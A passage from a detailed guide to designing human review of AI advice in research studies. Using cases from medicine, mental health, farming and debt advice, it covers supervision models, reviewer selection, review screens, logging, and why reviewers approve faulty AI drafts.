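These weights are judgements, so the team should set them before it sees any results and check whether halving or doubling them changes the conclusion. In the 1% case, review prevents more harm than it causes once the errors that reviewers fix are on average about 1.7 times as harmful as the ones they add. A team that is confident of a tenfold difference doesn't need to agree on the exact figure.

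It matters that a refers to the errors reviewers actually catch. If three of the AI's 30 errors could kill someone and 27 are trivial, reviewers who catch 18 of the trivial ones and none of the lethal ones have a detection rate of 60%, but all three lethal errors still reach participants.

### Live supervision at a Boston clinic

For the Boston study of Google's medical chatbot AMIE, Brodeur and colleagues trained seven board-certified internists to supervise the chats. Each patient joined a video call and shared their screen, and the supervising physician then went out of view while the patient typed. The researchers paused recruitment after ten patients and read all the transcripts to check that the supervision worked. They then continued to 100 patients without changing the protocol.

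A supervisor had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- Someone seemed to be in immediate danger of harm, whether the patient or another person.
- The conversation with the AI was causing the patient significant distress.
- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm in what AMIE or the patient had written.
- The patient asked to stop.

The supervisor went through any errors on the same call as soon as the chat ended, so the patient had a possibly mistaken diagnosis for only a few minutes. AMIE presented its diagnoses as possibilities to raise with a doctor, whom the patient was due to see within five days. The researchers withheld the treatment plans it drafted. The doctor got a transcript, but in 16 of the 60 surveys returned, doctors said they hadn't had a chance to read it before the visit.

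The supervisors never stopped a chat, and two of their three remarks to patients added something AMIE had left out rather than correcting an error. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. A reviewer who only looked for false statements could easily have missed both omissions.

Zero stops in 100 chats rules out a high rate of dangerous conversations, at least of the kind supervisors would recognise. A run of 100 chats without a stop would almost never happen if one chat in ten needed stopping, but it would happen 37% of the time if the true rate were one in 100. If the true rate is p, the chance of no stops in 100 chats is (1−p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. That 3% is the usual upper limit for a result like this. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of chats, so a team would need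 about 3,000 chats without a stop to rule out a rate above one in 1,000.

Even the 3% limit is slightly optimistic, because it combines chats from two models. After 50 chats, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the system had become slow, and they expected only slightly worse performance. Each model therefore had about 50 chats, and zero stops in 50 chats is compatible with a stop rate of nearly 6%.

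The result also applies only to the patients who were enrolled. Clinic staff had screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. Two people passed this screening, but the researchers had to remove them during the chat because the problem they wanted to discuss wasn't the one on their chart. A team that sorts participants by their stated complaint should expect similar mismatches. Patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them more careful about what they typed.

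Finally, a count of stops measures only what supervisors did, so it would still be zero if AMIE and the supervisor had both missed something. Physicians who had not supervised the chats later graded them, and found that AMIE had asked too little about past illnesses in two cases and about medication in one. These omissions don't sound like reasons to stop a chat, but they show that a second reader finds problems. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) calls the system "conversationally safe", which is fair for the screened patients in this study but too strong for anyone else.

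Live supervision makes most sense for the first few dozen users of a system that could do serious harm, when nobody yet knows how it fails. The supervisor can catch problems within seconds and see how the patient reacts. But live supervision takes a physician's whole attention for one patient at a time, and the video call kept people out because nobody could take part on a phone. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), Google tested a less demanding arrangement with actors as patients. The AI took the history but could not give advice until a physician approved it.

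### Checking messages after delivery

A trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to the chatbot or to a waiting list. Therabot answered participants immediately. According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, trained staff checked every response after it was sent and contacted the participant if a response was inappropriate.

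Staff made 13 such corrections, for example when Therabot gave medical advice, and intervened another 15 times over safety concerns such as talk of suicide. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, the Dartmouth group that built the chatbot, reports that users sent an average of 260 messages each. With about 100 users, that makes roughly 26,000 messages, so staff corrected about one reply in every 2,000. If staff had approved each reply first, they would have delayed thousands of harmless replies to stop each bad one, and few people would keep talking to a chatbot if they had to wait an hour for each reply. The 13 corrections include only the mistakes that staff recognised.

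Human reviewers rarely read every message in this field. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of the research, found that only a few projects maintained human oversight and that most of the others reported no human monitoring.

Vermont has since adopted a stricter rule than the Dartmouth team followed. Valley News (2026) reports that, under a law signed in June 2026, patients may get an AI's mental health advice only after a licensed professional has checked it. The text from the Vermont Legislature (2026) forbids companies to offer mental health services to the public, with or without AI, unless a professional provides them or they are part of a study that an ethics or privacy board has approved. Researchers running an approved trial could therefore probably still check messages after delivery, but they should ask a lawyer first.

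Alan, a French health insurer, shortened the delay before review to minutes. Its members could already ask a doctor medical questions by chat when it added an AI assistant called Mo in 2024. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes how a general practitioner had to rate each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes of its being sent. The doctor could hide a message but then had to take over the conversation. At the end, the doctor rated the whole exchange and wrote to the patient.

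Over three weeks, Mo completed 298 conversations and sent 1,265 messages. Doctors rated 45 messages as poor and hid three. They judged that one conversation contained potentially dangerous inaccuracies, but rated no conversation as dangerous overall. Only the doctors supervising Mo judged its safety, and Alan paid for the study and employs most of its authors.

Patients typically replied to Mo in about a minute, so a doctor who took the full 15 minutes to hide a message would often do so after the patient had read and answered it. That may not matter for a question about a rash, but 15 minutes is too long for advice to take a second tablet. Alan's doctors typically replied within five minutes when they handled chats alone, so having them approve Mo's riskier messages before patients saw them might have added very little delay.

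All of this requires a record of what the AI wrote. In *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026), patients in San Diego could ask an AI about their own test results. The researchers checked some answers at the start but did not log or systematically review the rest, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They asked 131 people how they liked the assistant, but without a log, nobody can now find out how many of those people got a wrong answer.

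### Escalating only what the AI can't answer

Involving people only when the AI reports that it has no answer takes less of their time. Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2024), in *ASHABot*, tried this with 20 community health workers in the Indian state of Rajasthan, who could ask GPT-4 questions over WhatsApp. The chatbot drew its answers from official guidelines and other material that doctors had selected. If it found no answer, it forwarded the question to the nurse-midwives who supervised the workers and waited until at least three of them agreed on a reply.

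The chatbot forwarded 264 such questions in 107 days, and the nurse-midwives reached agreement on only 19. Those answers took an average of 59 hours to arrive, by which time the health workers had usually found out some other way. The 15 nurse-midwives ignored most of the chatbot's requests. They got nothing for the extra work and found some of the questions silly. Some feared being judged if they admitted on record that they didn't know an answer. Others couldn't safely answer a question about a dose because it was unclear whether the dose was for the mother or the newborn, and the system gave them no way to ask.

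Better pay and a reply button might fix much of that. A deeper problem is that nobody routinely approves the answers that the AI doesn't flag as uncertain. In a pilot, field staff put 374 questions to the chatbot. It answered 299, of which nine (3%) were inaccurate and another 17 were accurate but incomplete. Escalation would have caught none of these, because the chatbot hadn't flagged them as uncertain. Three of the nine errors came from the chatbot repeating government-approved documents that contained inconsistencies, such as conflicting doses.

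This arrangement spared the nurse-midwives about five questions in six. It is reasonable for general information that health workers can check against a handbook. For answers about doses, the team should add a review before release, however certain the answer seems.

Utah's prescription scheme shows the opposite fault. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Zach Boyd, the head of the state's AI office, thinks the system has been too cautious so far because it often passes uncontroversial cases to doctors. Utah has also removed several medicines from the scheme over safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeats, in effect sorting outputs by harm after the launch.

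### Starting with full review and easing off

The Utah scheme also changes its form of review as evidence builds up. According to Fortune (2026), a doctor reviews the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine before the AI may handle that category alone, and then 10% of later cases. (Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the limit as the first 250 patients.) This concentrates the doctors' time at the start, when it is most useful because nobody yet knows what mistakes the system makes.

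Research teams could copy the idea, but by the same rule of thumb as before, 250 renewals without a mistake are compatible with an error rate of up to 1.2%, or 120 errors in 10,000 renewals. A 10% sample is also bad at finding rare faults. If ten of those 10,000 renewals were dangerous, the sample would contain about one. A team should therefore reduce review first for outputs whose mistakes it can still correct afterwards, and return to full review whenever the model or its instructions change.

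### Emergencies

In an emergency, reviewing advice before release can do more harm than it prevents. Suppose the AI gives wrong advice 5% of the time, wrong advice does 10 points of harm, and waiting an hour for review does each participant 1 point of harm on average. Even if reviewers caught every error, review would prevent an average of half a point of harm per participant, less than the wait causes.

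The team can avoid this by having clinicians approve the emergency message in advance. The software sends it as soon as a participant mentions, say, chest pain, and alerts someone on duty. Therabot worked similarly. When it detected talk of suicide, it showed a button for calling 911 or a crisis line, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

Someone still has to respond to the alert. Participants used Therabot more at difficult times such as the middle of the night, when a reviewer who works office hours is asleep. In a small pilot of another chatbot, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off an automatic safety alert, and staff reviewed every alert within two hours. None of those participants needed a call, but two hours would have been too long for someone in immediate danger.

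A study that has no reviewers available at night should consider switching the AI off during those hours. It then needs to tell participants clearly where to get help while the service is closed. Alan ran Mo only between 9 am and 11 pm, within its doctors' working hours, and passed psychological emergencies straight to a human.

The software may also miss an emergency, since people often leave out the important symptom in their first message. Every screen that asks a participant to wait for a reviewer should therefore list the symptoms that need immediate care.

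For health advice in general, a sensible rule is to send "get help now" immediately and hold "you can stay at home" until a clinician approves it. This rule will cause false alarms. A villager may spend a week's income on an unnecessary journey to hospital, and a participant who has had several false alarms may ignore a correct warning. The team should count the false alarms and be ready to pay for the journeys.

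## Choosing reviewers and designing what they see

Once a team knows which recommendations need checking, it needs reviewers who can recognise a bad one, and it has to give them the information to do so. An expert on pesticides will still miss errors if the screen doesn't show which crop the farmer grows.

### Who should review

Reviewers need to know the subject, because dangerous mistakes often sound right to everyone else. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons at an Indian hospital answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, sometimes by correcting a GPT-4o draft. The drafts were mostly accurate, but one falsely assured patients that no needle goes into the eye, and another told them to fast for six hours before surgery. Six hours suits a general anaesthetic, but cataract patients usually get a local one and need to fast for only two.

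Much of the surgeons' editing drew on local knowledge. They changed dollars to rupees, referred to the type of operation more common in India, and added warnings about sun and dust. One explained that a question about swimming needs a different answer for a villager who swims in a well than for someone who uses a city pool. Interpreting farmers' measurements also takes local knowledge. O'Reilly's *Generative AI for Farming* notes that "a bag of rice" may mean ten kilos to one farmer and five to another who sells to a different buyer.

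A reviewer should also know what participants can buy. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five AI services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, and reports a survey of over 800 of their users. Half of the farmers who hadn't acted on the advice said they couldn't get or afford the supplies. The Ghanaian pest adviser deals with this by sending each draft to an officer who works in the farmer's area.

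Reviewers need to understand the participant's language as people actually type and speak it. When a farmer phones one of the services that Collis and colleagues describe, software typically turns the speech into text and translates it into English. A language model writes an answer, which the software translates back and reads aloud. A reviewer who sees only the English could approve an answer to a mistranslated question. They also wouldn't notice if the translation back into the farmer's language had dropped a "not".

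Ideally, reviewers didn't build the tool and don't report to the people who did. A developer may want the tool to look good, or may treat a fault as something to fix later. The case for independence is based more on common sense than on measurement, but the precaution is usually easy to take. Developers know the tool's faults best, so they should help train the reviewers. If the only agronomist available also wrote the tool's reference material, an outsider should at least read a sample of the agronomist's decisions.

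Finally, reviewers need the authority to reject a draft without having to persuade anyone first. The protocol can grant that authority, but a nurse whose manager complains about every delay isn't really free to use it. Reviewers' pay and appraisals shouldn't depend on how many drafts they approve.

### A specialist, a generalist or two readers

Specialists are the obvious reviewers for difficult advice, but having them review the rest often wastes their time. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024) studied CataractBot, a WhatsApp assistant for cataract patients, over 24 weeks at an Indian hospital. Five doctors checked its medical answers, and two patient coordinators checked its answers about matters such as appointments and insurance. The doctors kept passing medical questions to the coordinators. The researchers looked at 60 questions that staff had redirected as if the software had misfiled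 them, and found that it had filed every one correctly. The doctors were delegating easy questions, such as what counts as a light meal before surgery.

Sharma and colleagues suggest making that arrangement official. A nurse educator or patient counsellor would check ordinary answers and pass risky or unclear ones to a doctor. Citizens Advice, a British charity that helps people with debt, benefits and housing, has divided the work in a similar way. According to *Introducing Caddy*, an adviser asks the AI assistant Caddy a question, and an experienced supervisor checks the answer before the adviser sees it.

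A generalist can't escalate a problem they don't notice, so some cases should go to the specialist automatically, such as any dose for a pregnant woman or any debt with a court date.

Two people could also read each draft independently. How much this helps depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose that each reader catches 60% of wrong recommendations and spoils 1% of correct ones, as in the earlier example, and that their mistakes are unrelated. A specialist who settles disagreements gets 90% of them right. Of 600 recommendations, the following number of errors would reach participants on average:

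| Arrangement | AI wrong 5% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 30 | 6 |
| One reader | 17.7 | 8.3 |
| Two readers, either can change the draft | 16.1 | 12.8 |
| Two readers, both must want the change | 19.3 | 3.9 |
| Two readers, a specialist settles disagreements | 7.4 | 2.5 |

If either reader can change the draft, adding a second reader catches more errors but also spoils more good advice, which does more harm than good when the AI is accurate. Sending the drafts they disagree on to a specialist works best in both cases. The specialist sees only about 26 of the 600 drafts in the first case and 15 in the second.

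Real readers won't do this well, because an error that fools one nurse will often fool another with the same training. Readers must also decide separately, or the second may just follow the first. Vedadi and colleagues cite radiology research in which multiple readers improved accuracy but greatly increased mental workload. In Rajasthan, Ramjee and colleagues had nurse-midwives settle unfamiliar questions by consensus, which takes several people's time for each answer.

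For most studies, a trained generalist with a specialist on call is probably the best use of money. Two reviewers make sense for the few recommendations that could kill or ruin someone, if enough staff are available.

### Training reviewers and writing down the standard

Training should start with the tool's known faults. During the pilot, the team can collect real examples of each one, such as a dose in the wrong unit, a missing warning or a source about another crop. Reviewers need new examples whenever the model changes. They also need to learn to use the screen, which takes less time. The eye surgeons had a session of about an hour, watching a demonstration and then practising on five questions with each editing method.

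Reviewers also need a written standard, because experts disagree about what is wrong. One surgeon in the editing study would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left in advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong". At the hospital using CataractBot, one doctor approved an answer of ten days and another changed it to two weeks. The senior surgeon who maintained the reference material added the correction without resolving the conflict. CataractBot then told patients "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days", and doctors kept correcting it to match their own preferences. A team should settle such questions in advance by choosing one figure or accepting a range.

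*Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) proposes short rules for farm advice. Advice on pesticides should cite the label or official guidance and never recommend an off-label dose or an unclear mixture. Advice on crop disease should give possibilities and ways to check them, and shouldn't make a definite diagnosis from text alone. Advice on fertiliser or investment shouldn't promise a fixed yield or profit. Reviewers can apply these rules quickly because they can see in the draft whether each is met.

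Money Advice Trust, a British debt charity, turned its standard into four questions. It tested an AI that drafts letters confirming the advice callers have just had by phone. The developers gave the AI a "gold standard" letter to imitate and rules from the financial regulator. The charity's *MaPS Transformation Grant* (2026) reports two pilots with 20 advisers each, covering 191 letters in the first and 370 in the second.

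| What advisers found | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| The letter reported the advice correctly | 72.8% | 81.1% |
| It left out something they expected | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| It included something it shouldn't have | 39.8% | 25.4% |
| The language was wrong or confusing | 28.9% | 27.0% |
| It passed on all four | 34.6% | 46.2% |

After the developers improved the AI between the pilots, it misreported advice less often and added less unwanted material, but omissions were exactly as common as before. Asking reviewers only whether the letter was good would not have revealed this difference.

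Advisers also rated 48% of letters green (ready to send) and 7% red (not suitable even after a quick edit). Amber meant that the letter needed no more than two or three minutes of editing. At least 19% of letters in each pilot misreported the advice, so many of those must have been rated amber or green. Rating letters by editing time makes sense for planning staff time, but a missing zero in a monthly repayment takes seconds to fix and could lead to someone losing their home. A study should rate potential harm separately.

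Before reviewers start work, each should judge the same set of practice cases on their own. The simplest score is the percentage on which two reviewers agree, but it can mislead when most drafts are good. Suppose that two reviewers judge 100 drafts and each rejects ten, but only four of those are the same drafts. They agree on 88 of the 100, which sounds respectable. Two people who each rejected 10% at random would agree on 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

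> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here, agreement corrected for chance is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two reviewers should discuss the 12 drafts they disagreed on and rewrite the standard where it was unclear.

How often reviewers agree depends heavily on the question they are asked. Two people who labelled 200 farmers' questions for *KrishokTech* agreed every time on whether the farmer had named a crop. Vedadi and colleagues asked three raters whether each of 1,309 turns in medical chats contained personal medical advice, and agreement was only 80%.

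Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong, so some practice cases need known errors, including omissions. Twenty drafts with errors are enough to show that someone isn't ready, but too few to measure their detection rate well. A reviewer who catches 15 of the 20 could have a true rate from about 53% to 89%.

### The review screen

The screen should open with the participant's own words. If the software has transcribed or translated them, the original should be one click away. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend this for voice messages in particular, because CataractBot answered "I don't know" to 27% of them, partly through transcription errors. They also suggest showing participants the transcript so that they can correct it. Software can also miss informal spellings. *KrishokTech* tested a filter for dangerous requests that recognised only formal English and Bengali script. It caught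 one of 85 requests with spellings such as "parakwat" for the weedkiller paraquat. With a dictionary of such variants, it caught all 85.

The reviewer sees the draft next, in a form they can edit. Sharma and colleagues compared having surgeons change the text themselves with having them tell the AI what to change.

| | Writing without AI | Editing directly | Instructing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
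| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time when the surgeon changed the draft | n/a | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Drafts changed | n/a | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Answers that other surgeons rated harmful | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Direct editing saved time mainly because surgeons left three-quarters of the drafts unchanged. Correcting a draft took about as long as writing a new answer. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been written, preferred both kinds of AI-assisted answer to those written from scratch. But the study had no group of answers made up only of unedited AI drafts, so it can't show whether the surgeons' changes improved the answers.

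Reviewers should always see the exact text that the participant will get. CataractBot uses AI to merge a doctor's correction into its first answer, then sends the result without showing it to the doctor. Sachdeva and colleagues checked 60 of these merged messages and found no mistakes, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to 5%. In the surgeons' study, the AI misapplied instructions five times. In one case, it was told to delete the third sentence of an answer and deleted the second. The surgeons could catch these mistakes because the screen highlighted every change.

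Sources should appear next to the claims they support. *AdvisorX* (Jiang, Haroon and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that drafts replies to university students for academic advisers to check. The tool lists each source with a page number or link. Stanford Law School reports that Caddy instead restricts its searches to trusted material, such as the British government's website and Citizens Advice's own guidance.

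An AI recommendation can cite a real source that doesn't apply to the case. In a test of 400 farm questions, a search that wasn't limited to one crop returned a passage about a different crop among its top five results for 146 of the questions. *KrishokTech* also warns that a citation doesn't prove the AI relied on the passage. The screen should show the passage, labeled with its crop or loan product, so that the reviewer can compare its figures with those in the recommendation.

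The review screen should have a separate place for noting missing information. Of the 200 farmers' questions about treatment, 30 didn't name a crop. *KrishokTech* prompts the farmer to name it before looking anything up, and prompts again if a photo seems to show a different crop from the one in the text. When AdvisorX lacks information, it puts a private note to the adviser beside the draft. It also dates the facts it holds about a student, and dates would be just as useful for a borrower's income. The eight advisers who tried it found vague, hedged drafts misleading. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the tool should decline to answer when its sources are insufficient.

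The reviewer then needs five choices:

- Approve sends the draft exactly as it appears.
- Edit sends the reviewer's version and keeps both.
- Hold back sends nothing except a notice that the answer will take longer.
- Replace lets the reviewer write a new answer or phone the participant.
- Escalate passes the case to a named person, with a note on what is unclear.

A button for asking the participant a question would also help. About 9% of the corrections by CataractBot's experts were really requests for more information, such as a patient's hospital number. The assistant couldn't handle a follow-up, so patients who supplied the information got "I don't know" again.

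Reviewers may replace an AI draft even when it contains no mistakes. Most of AdvisorX's testers thought its reply to a student at risk of failing a course was accurate but still wanted to answer personally. The screen should therefore include a field for reviewers to explain why they replaced a draft, or the team will count these cases as AI errors.

All of this should work on a phone if reviewers will use one. Three of the nine surgeons did a session on their phones even though the researchers had asked them to use a computer, and they found it awkward to move the cursor and delete long passages.

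### When nobody acts

When review happens before release, a draft should stay unsent until somebody approves it. Caddy, an AI tool used by Citizens Advice offices, launched with this rule. *Caddy*, a summary of the project, reports that answers took about four minutes, including the check, and that 80% needed no revision. The rule may since have loosened. The British government's page *Building better frontline services* now says Caddy sends answers for human checks "when needed" and that over 40 offices use it.

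CataractBot sent patients an answer in about nine seconds, marked as unverified, and an expert's verdict followed after an average of two hours and 40 minutes. If the first expert didn't respond within three hours, the system also asked a second. After six hours it reminded both. *CataractBot* (2024) reports that doctors asked for another reminder, a list of overdue questions sent three times a day.

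The second expert was needed for 52% of medical questions and 69% of practical ones. About 1% of medical questions never got a verdict, compared with 25% of practical ones. In 12% of these cases, an expert had marked the answer as wrong but never wrote a correction, although the system had sent those patients a message to wait for one.

Escalation therefore needs a final step that doesn't depend on a busy expert. If a farmer asks for advice at 9 a.m. and plans to spray at 5 p.m., a second reviewer might get the draft at noon. If neither reviewer has acted by 3 p.m., a coordinator phones the farmer to say the advice isn't ready.

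Closing a window or letting a session time out must never approve a draft. If the participant writes again while a draft is waiting, the reviewer should see the new message before deciding. Drafts should expire, because advice to spray today may be wrong after a night of rain.

### What the log must keep

The log should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct what happened. Li and colleagues define a record for each case with the question, the AI's draft, the final advice, the officer's decision, the system's response time and whether the draft came from stored advice. This is a good start, but the record has no field for the officer's name or reading time, and the only decisions it allows are "verify" and "modify", so it can't record a refusal.

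A fuller log for a study would contain:

- the participant's original message, with any photo, recording, transcript or translation
- the AI's draft, the versions of the model and its instructions, and the passages it retrieved
- who opened the draft, when they did so, when they decided and what they chose
- the reason for any change, and how much harm the original could have done
- the final text, and when the participant received it
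- every escalation and missed deadline

The time a draft is open on the screen can overstate reading time, because people stop to answer the phone or make tea. Sharma and colleagues gave their surgeons a timer that they could pause when interrupted.

A full log also creates a privacy problem. The CataractBot team kept no recordings, to protect patients, so they couldn't find out later why voice messages had failed. Researchers could ask participants for permission to keep recordings for a few weeks. Reviewers should also know what the log records about them and who will see it.

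### The g-AMIE study

Vedadi and colleagues at Google ran the most detailed test of such a design. They built g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"), a version of the medical chatbot AMIE that interviews a patient but is not allowed to give a diagnosis, treatment or any other advice tailored to that patient. A physician reads the results later and decides what to tell the patient. Unlike the physicians who supervised the Boston chats live, this physician doesn't have to be present for the conversation.

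The chatbot first takes a general history, then asks questions to distinguish between possible diagnoses, and finally summarises the conversation so that the patient can correct any mistakes. A second AI component checks each reply for medical advice and rewrites it if necessary. A third drafts a medical note and a message to the patient.

Ten physicians helped to design the reviewer's screen, called the clinician cockpit. It shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message to the patient on the right. The note has the headings that physicians already use: what the patient reports, measurable findings, likely diagnoses and the plan. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

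The researchers tested this with actors playing patients in 60 invented cases. In half, the condition was one that British guidance expects a physician assistant to handle independently. Each case was acted out three times, with a different interviewer:

- g-AMIE
- one of 20 primary care physicians with little experience of independent practice
- one of ten nurse practitioners or ten physician assistants, who often work under a physician's supervision

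The human interviewers had to follow the same rule against giving advice, and they wrote their own notes and messages. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, then reviewed the results without knowing who had done the interview. Finally, 19 independent physicians rated the interviews and the notes, before and after editing.

| | g-AMIE | Primary care physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
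|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first (scored by an AI) | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20% | 16.7% |

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text. The comparison figure comes from an earlier study and doesn't include time for follow-up consultations. Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on those from the human interviewers, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer.

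Physicians' edits did little to improve g-AMIE's diagnoses. They made the diagnosis better in four of 60 cases (6.7%), worse in 13 (21.7%) and neither in 43. A simple test of 13 against four gives a p-value of about 0.05, so the evidence that review did harm is suggestive but not conclusive. The results show no sign of an overall improvement that would justify the physicians' time.

The physicians consistently removed details that g-AMIE had made up, and their edits tended to improve the advice on follow-up. However, the edits also tended to worsen g-AMIE's choice of tests, which had been good to begin with. The independent raters thought the final message hadn't been edited appropriately in 43% of cases.

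Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations. Experts disagree, so a rater may have marked down an edit that another physician would have welcomed. The reviewers had general instructions but no training in the task. In later interviews, seven of them described editing as mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and the billing office at once. They could only send the message or arrange a follow-up, and wanted other options, such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or calling an ambulance. Regression towards the mean may also have contributed, since g-AMIE's diagnoses started out better and had more room to get worse.

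The researchers stress that the study used actors instead of patients, that its cases don't represent a normal clinic, and that the human interviewers were working in an unfamiliar way. The study therefore shouldn't be used to rank clinicians against AI. All the researchers worked for Google's parent company, which paid for the study. They expect g-AMIE to do better as reviewers get used to working with AI. That is possible, but reviewers who have a full clinic and have already checked hundreds of drafts might also do worse than volunteers who knew that researchers were watching.

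### What finance and farming reviewers need instead

The cockpit suited physicians because they already thought in terms of its headings. A debt counsellor or an extension officer needs the same basic layout but different facts.

| | Borrowing advice | Pesticide advice |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's situation | Income, regular bills and every known debt, each with a date | Crop, growth stage, location, field size, photo, earlier spraying |
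| What to check the draft against | The loan contract and a fresh calculation of the total cost | The official dose range, approved products and what local shops sell |
| What is often missing | Informal loans, other people who rely on the income, a court date | The crop, the size of the sprayer, the date of harvest |
| What the draft must mention | What happens after a missed payment | Protective clothing, distance from water, how long to wait before harvest |
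| Extra choice | Phone before the participant signs | Ask for another photo or send an officer |

For borrowing, the most useful feature may be a calculator that works out the total repayment from the contract and shows it beside the AI's draft. Suppose a trader wants 20,000 shillings for six months at a flat 8% a month, but the AI treats the rate as 8% a year. Its draft gives the total repayment as 20,800 shillings, when the correct figure is 29,600. Either figure looks plausible in a paragraph of friendly advice, but a reviewer who saw both would notice the mistake at once.

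Debt reviewers also need a record of what the participant said. Money Advice Trust's advisers could compare each letter with a call they had taken themselves, but most study reviewers will never have spoken to the participant. Joseph (2026) writes in *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* that the letters must always be reviewed, though the charity was still deciding how much human oversight the finished system would have.

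For pesticides, the screen should give the dose in the measure the farmer uses. If a label allows 400 ml per hectare, a farmer who sprays ten knapsacks over a hectare needs 40 ml in each, while one who sprays five needs 80 ml. An officer can't check "40 ml per knapsack" without knowing how many knapsacks the farmer uses per hectare. Software can compare the dose with the official range before the officer opens the draft. The officer's time is better spent checking whether the photo shows the disease named in the draft and whether the farmer can afford the treatment.

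## Why reviewers approve wrong advice

A reviewer can approve a message that could kill someone, even when they know the subject and have the right facts on the screen. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025), the experiment closest to a study reviewer's job, practising doctors checked AI-written replies to patients and approved most of the faulty ones.

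### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Biro's team recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each physician went through 18 messages of the kind patients send their doctor online. Every message came with an AI-drafted reply, which the physician could edit before "sending" it to the fictitious patient. Four of the drafts contained a serious error, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes all four:

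- One got the name of a medicine wrong through a typing error.
- One gave out-of-date guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One took a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug and gave general advice about stomach viruses.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI responses containing four errors. The average physician missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician corrected all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, and 15 missed the child's emergency.

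Depending on the error, between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. A study team that took edits as a sign of careful reading would have counted those physicians as good reviewers.

The physicians liked the tool. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted its performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

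The experiment was small, with twenty physicians and four errors, and no real patient could have been harmed. Every physician worked from AI drafts, so we don't know how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply, though some probably would have. But the typing error and the outdated vaccine guidance were already in the drafts, and a physician writing from scratch would have had much less reason to make either mistake.

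### How a wrong draft gets approved

The draft changes what the reviewer looks for. A reviewer might wonder about diabetes after reading only the message about the sick child, but with a reply about stomach viruses beside it, they are more likely to ask whether the reply is clear and kind. Psychologists call this influence of a first answer on later judgement anchoring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports that people rely on an AI more when they see its recommendation before forming their own view.

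Reviewers can anchor on advice from a person as well as from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians got the same wrong advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy suffered about equally in both cases. If a team replaced its AI with a junior member of staff, its reviewers would still lean towards the recommendations they were shown.

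People also check less carefully when a system is usually right. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, 14 of the 18 drafts were fine, which they wrote "may have resulted in vigilance decrement". The effect may be worst when the AI misses something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. They seem to have taken the missing prompt as a sign that there was nothing to find. The study was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors, so the exact figures are only a rough guide.

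Rare errors are hard to catch even for someone who never stops paying attention. Suppose that a reviewer gets a feeling that something is off about 60% of wrong drafts, and also about 5% of correct ones. Whether the feeling is worth acting on depends on how often the AI is wrong:

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Wrong drafts that feel off, per 1,000 | Correct drafts that feel off, per 1,000 | Chance that the feeling is right |
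|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 40 | 75% |
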